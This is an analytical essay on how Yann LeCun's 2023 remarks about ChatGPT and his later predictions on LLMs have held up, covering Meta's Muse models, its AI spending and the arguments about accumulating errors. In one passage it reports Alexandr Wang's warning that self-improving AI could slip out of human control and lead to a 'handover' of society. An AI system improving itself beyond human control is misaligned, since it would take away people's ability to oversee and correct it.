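Some of these comparisons are shaky. Meta ran the rival models itself where it could, and cautioned that it may not have given them the best prompts and tools. It also said the SWE-Marathon scores were not a controlled comparison, partly because some rivals' scores came from their makers' own programming tools. The lead on legal work is large in relative terms, but Muse Wonder Full still failed almost seven tasks in eight. Muse Wonder Full was two points behind on the Intelligence Index, which is probably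 the most informative result because its tests cover many skills and are run by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis.

Muse Ember followed on 9 November. It is a small, cheap model for agents that handle parts of a larger job, and the first Meta trained with help from Muse Wonder. In Meta's tests, it matched Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's entry-level model, on the Artificial Analysis index at about a third of the price, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*. It also beat both Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's comparable model, on seven of nine other benchmarks, mostly by a few percentage points.

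Eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta had a model nearly as good as its rivals' best and a small one that competed well on price. The early results favour Zuckerberg over LeCun on whether hiring the expensive recruits was a good idea. They do not settle the larger argument about LLMs, because Meta caught up with companies that were using the same technology.

### Spending and returns

In its third-quarter results, Meta forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta had raised the bottom of the range in every quarterly report since January, when it was $115 billion. Analysts expected about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure, which implies that Meta spent a little over $70 billion in 2025. It had spent $39 billion in 2024.

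"Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in the same results. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. Operating income fell by 37% to $13 billion, mainly because of a $10 billion charge to settle a case with state attorneys general over the safety of young users, and AI had little to do with the fall. Without the charge, operating income would have risen to $22.9 billion. The effect of the building programme is easier to see in free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, which fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion. To keep paying for AI, Meta said it would move money out of its loss-making virtual reality business and create a new class of stock.

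Whether Zuckerberg is right depends on which investments he meant. Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, so it must account for nearly all of the growth. Better AI may well have helped Meta sell advertisements, but it was doing so before Meta had a competitive language model. The Muse models are too new to have contributed much.

Benjamin Black, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, thought the Muse agent could conceivably bring in up to 8% of Meta's revenue by 2030, or about $36 billion a year (Nusca, 2026, *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta*). That is roughly a quarter of what Meta will spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, since data centres last for years and also support the advertising business. Even so, an agent as successful as Black imagined would not justify the spending by itself. Meta would also need large gains in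 advertising or a product it has not yet launched.

### Wang and LeCun in November 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. On 22 November Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He thought it was clear that AI models would become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and said the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

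Wang's warning drew the most attention. He found it hard to imagine how people could keep control of AI that improved itself without constraints, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Zuckerberg had been less gloomy in an essay that August, which Giella (2026) described in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Zuckerberg had been surprised to find other AI developers so "filled with doom", and thought the best course was to give superintelligence to everyone. After a backlash, Wang stressed that loss of control was not inevitable. He pointed out that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself.

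Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here and welcomed everyone to the singularity. LeCun replied the same day that an AI that still could not drive was an odd kind of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, set this remark against Wang's post instead of Musk's. According to a fuller account in a Telugu news report from Andhrajyothy (2026), LeCun wrote that he had just learned that the world had superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old does without any training, and that it was better not to bring up cats.

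A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions, whereas a Level 4 car, such as Tesla's Cybercab, can do so only in certain places and conditions. LeCun's complaint was therefore narrower than saying that no car can drive itself, since some can. He had made it before, using the same example of the 17-year-old, in a talk at Columbia Engineering while he was still at Meta.

The proof was consistent with what LeCun had been saying that autumn. In Seoul on 12 October he had told reporters that current AI mostly replayed knowledge people had already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The exception was large because AI would most need those skills to automate its own research. Wang expected the models Meta and its rivals were already building to achieve that automation. LeCun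 maintained that dealing with the physical world would take a different kind of system, however good LLMs became at mathematics.

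## How the remark and LeCun's later predictions have held up

LeCun's remark in January 2023 was mostly a judgement about the present. It had no date or probability, so nobody can grade it as a resolvable forecast, which is a prediction clear enough that people who disagree can later agree whether it came true. Later events still help in assessing the remark, because they revealed what OpenAI, Google and Meta had at the time. LeCun was right that ChatGPT's techniques were not new, but wrong to deny that OpenAI had a lead. He has also made firmer predictions about LLMs, some of which have failed. Most of those with deadlines are still open.

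### OpenAI's lead

If LeCun meant only the model behind ChatGPT, he was roughly right. GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Google's largest PaLM model had already scored 69.3%. He also said that "half a dozen startups" had very similar technology. The startup Anthropic released its first Claude model two months later.

But he was talking about OpenAI as a laboratory, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before he spoke. It released the model on 14 March 2023, with an MMLU score of 86.4%. PaLM 2, which Google released that May, scored 78%. OpenAI was ahead when LeCun spoke, though his mistake is excusable because he could not have known GPT-4's results in January.

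The scores in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and in Meta's papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3 give a rough measure of how far behind Meta was:

| OpenAI model | MMLU | Meta model that caught up | MMLU | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | 70.0% | Llama 2 70B (18 July 2023) | 68.9% | 7½ months |
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 86.4% | Llama 3.1 405B (23 July 2024) | 87.3% | 16 months |

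A Meta model soon scored within about a point of the model behind ChatGPT, but Meta took more than twice as long to match GPT-4. By then OpenAI had released the newer GPT-4o.

MMLU is only one test, and it overstates how close Llama 2 came to GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs, Llama 2 70B scored 29.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%. MMLU is also a poor measure of how well a model holds a conversation, which was what people liked about ChatGPT. Changing the wording of the prompt can shift a score by a point or so, so differences that small mean little. The 16-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is far too large to explain that way.

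### Why Google and Meta had held back

LeCun said that Google and Meta had "a lot to lose" from systems that made things up. According to Digital Trends, he had agreed on Twitter with a *New York Times* article that made the same point. Carpenter noted that many observers thought the same about Google.

Google's experience supports him. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, contained an error about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. The risk to its reputation was as large as before, but because of ChatGPT, Google now had more to lose by waiting.

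The explanation works less well for Meta, which had not held back much. It released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica in 2022, and both embarrassed it. Its lawyers did resist an open release of LLaMA, so the caution was real, but Meta was also short of suitable chips and had not made generative AI products a priority. The best model it had ready in February 2023, the largest LLaMA, scored well below GPT-3.5 on MMLU and was not a chatbot, although LeCun had suggested that Meta had something like ChatGPT and had chosen not to release it.

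His promise that "we're going to see this" from Meta came true eight months later, in September 2023, when the company launched its assistant and an image generator. A slide from a Harvard talk by LeCun (2024) shows a sample request for the image generator: a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. Meta then released tools for advertisers, as he had expected. But Cade Metz had asked about FAIR's public reputation, and FAIR never became known for breakthroughs the way OpenAI was.

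### What a model can learn from text

LeCun made his most specific prediction before ChatGPT existed, in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview published in January 2022. He said it is obvious that an object on a table will move if you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

That prediction had failed by the spring of 2023, when the models behind ChatGPT could answer such questions. They were not repeating his interview, because nearly all their pretraining text dated from September 2021 or earlier. People seldom write such facts down, as LeCun said, but they write a great deal that takes them for granted, such as stories in which someone bumps a table and the cups spill, and a model can learn the pattern from those. If a correct answer is not evidence of understanding, as a defender might argue,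 then no answer from a model could ever count against the prediction.

In *Debating Technology*, a World Economic Forum session at Davos in January 2025, LeCun supported the argument with numbers. He estimated that an LLM trains on up to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which he said was almost all the public text on the internet. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount of data through the eyes, at about two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. He concluded that AI would never reach human level "by just training on text".

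The comparison is limited evidence, because bytes measure the quantity of data and not how much someone can learn from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text condenses what many people have already worked out. Many developers also train LLMs on images and video. LeCun replies that the method does not carry over to video, because a model can give a probability to every word in the dictionary, but nobody can list every possible next frame. He called predicting video this way "completely intractable", which is why JEPA, his alternative, predicts only the main features of a scene. This argument is stronger than the byte count, but whether it holds depends on how well each kind of model comes to handle the physical world.

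### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs concerns the way they write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every token has a probability e of being wrong. In notes on a keynote that LeCun gave at MIT in July 2023, Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, gives his formula for the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct:

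P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the chance is about 0.004%.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on three assumptions: that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent of one another, and that a model never recovers from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute all three. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended heavily on distant context. Most of the others are easy to predict from the words around them. They therefore give the k important tokens their own error rate:

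P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 0.004%. If only 90 important tokens have that error rate and the rest have none, the chance is 40%. This doesn't defeat LeCun's argument by itself, because if 9% of tokens are still important in a 10,000-token answer, the chance falls to about 0.01%. To avoid that, the number of important tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

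Errors that depend on one another can also make matters worse. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a rough model of the process has each mistake left in the context raise the chance of another:

q_t ≈ q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q_t is the chance of failure at step t, q̄ is that chance when all earlier steps are correct, and c is the effect of earlier mistakes. If q̄ were 1% and c were 0.05, the failure rate would reach 11% by the fiftieth step. These values are illustrative, as the paper does not estimate them.

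Experiments on arithmetic point to a similar effect. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), models often got the last digit of a multiplication wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. The researchers still found LeCun's argument "not fully satisfying". They suggested that a model may detect that its output is already wrong and then produce more wrong output.

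The assumption that models cannot recover is the weakest of the three. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats the inability to roll back an early error as the main structural weakness of these models. A model cannot delete a token it has produced, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and try again, which Arbuzov and colleagues describe as routine. People can also have a model solve a problem several times and take the most common answer. In one study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, this raised scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting would not help much if every long attempt were almost certain to fail.

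The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme case. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models had produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an irreparable error, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 36 million.

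LeCun could fairly reply that Lean exposes faulty steps, whereas his formula describes a model that writes without a check. But people do combine LLMs with checkers, so the formula may describe an unaided model reasonably well and still be a poor guide to what LLMs can achieve in practice. LeCun has not given up his conclusion. PPC Land reported that his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 included the statement "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed".

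### The five-year deadline

According to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023), LeCun said in May 2023 that autoregressive LLMs had a very short shelf life and that in five years no one in their right mind would use them. At Davos in January 2025, he gave LLMs "probably three to five years" and again said that nobody in their right mind would use them within five years. The final deadline had moved from May 2028 to January 2030, so it was still five years away. He also softened the claim at Davos by adding that he meant LLMs as "the central component of any AI system", a version that could be true even if people kept using LLMs every day.

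| Prediction | When LeCun made it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with its table | January 2022 (published) | None | Failed |
| LLMs will revolutionise software engineering | May 2023 | None | Came true |
| No one in their right mind will use autoregressive LLMs | May 2023 | May 2028 | Pending, and unlikely |
| Long answers drift exponentially away from the correct one | May and July 2023 | None | Failed for LLMs that can check their work |
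| LLMs will not be the central component of any AI system | January 2025 | January 2028 to January 2030 | Pending |
| AI will not reach human level within two years | January 2025 | January 2027 | Pending, and likely to hold on his definition |
| LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence | January 2026 | None | Untestable as it stands |

The prediction for 2028 has 17 months left. Only an extraordinary change would make it come true, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all still build their main products on LLMs. The Davos version has more time, but it will be harder to judge. Developers already give LLMs memory, tools and the ability to process images, additions that LeCun dismissed as attempts to "bolt some warts on them". If these additions keep growing, people will disagree about whether the LLM is still the central component. The claim that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence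 is hard to judge for the same reason, and it has no deadline.

### LeCun's view in 2026

In January 2026 LeCun said that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that AI needed a completely different approach, Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. But at a Paris conference in July, he said that they handled sequences of symbols well (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he said that LLMs do well in two domains, mathematics and programming, because reasoning there consists of "the mere manipulation of symbols". For everyday tasks that require common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there".

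LeCun's central idea has hardly changed since the podcast, where he said text contains only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know about the world. He already thought language was simpler than physical reality, and at Davos in 2025 he used this to explain why AI could pass the bar exam but no robot could do what a cat does. The Decoder reported that he made a similar argument in a public debate with Adam Brown, who thought larger language models would keep becoming more capable.

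However, he has narrowed his claims about what LLMs cannot do. The notes from May 2023 list reasoning, planning and arithmetic among their weaknesses. At Davos in 2025 he named reasoning and complex planning, along with persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world, and said that LLMs were "not capable of any of this". By 2026 he was making an exception for reasoning in mathematics and programming, which is a sensible response to the evidence but also a retreat from his earlier position. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would seem to require a good deal of reasoning, and probably planning as well.

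His current position can be tested. It would be seriously weakened if a system built around an LLM learned to do housework in unfamiliar homes. His timetable is modest. In April he told Brown University (2026) that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

### What Meta's spending proves

Meta's spending on AI is compatible with LeCun's remark, because a company can invest heavily in a technology without considering it new. LeCun had said that Meta would build systems like ChatGPT and had named a profitable use for them. He also did not direct the spending, much of which went on advertising and recommendations.

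Spending is also weak evidence that a technology will succeed. Meta had already renamed itself after the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that LeCun described on the podcast as "the next step in the internet". In 2026 it decided to shift money from the metaverse to AI. The AI spending shows that Zuckerberg came to believe in LLMs. His confidence deserves some weight because he had access to good information about them, but he had also been confident about the metaverse.

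The better criticism of LeCun is that the novelty of ChatGPT's techniques was a poor predictor of its impact. He compared it with IBM's Watson and Sebastian Thrun's self-driving car, which were impressive but changed most people's lives very little in the years that followed. The comparison was fair as a judgment of the science, but it suggested that ChatGPT would have as little effect.

When he made his remark, LeCun could have recognised from his own career that language models, an old technique, were becoming far more important without any great change in the idea behind them. He developed convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s. On the podcast he recalled that in the mid-2000s they still lost to methods that relied more on hand engineering. People changed their minds mainly because larger datasets and faster chips became available.

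As a Meta executive, LeCun had an interest in playing down a competitor, and he explained the lack of a Meta chatbot as if caution were the only obstacle. His broader doubts about LLMs are harder to attribute to self-interest. He expressed them before ChatGPT came out and kept doing so while Meta was betting on LLMs, which cannot have helped his position there. Since leaving, he has had the opposite incentive, because AMI Labs is worth more if LLMs turn out to be a dead end. His doubts were much the same under both incentives, so they are probably sincere.

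Judging LeCun by this remark also introduces a bias, since people remember it largely because it seems to have aged badly. Anyone who speaks as often and as bluntly as he does will, over the years, say things that critics can use. In the talk where he gave LLMs five years, he also predicted that they would revolutionise software engineering, but that prediction gets far less attention. A fair comparison would apply the same test to his opponents. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years and replace the work of all software developers within one. The research forecast looks much more plausible after the Riemann proof. The forecast about developers has until January 2027 and will almost certainly fail.
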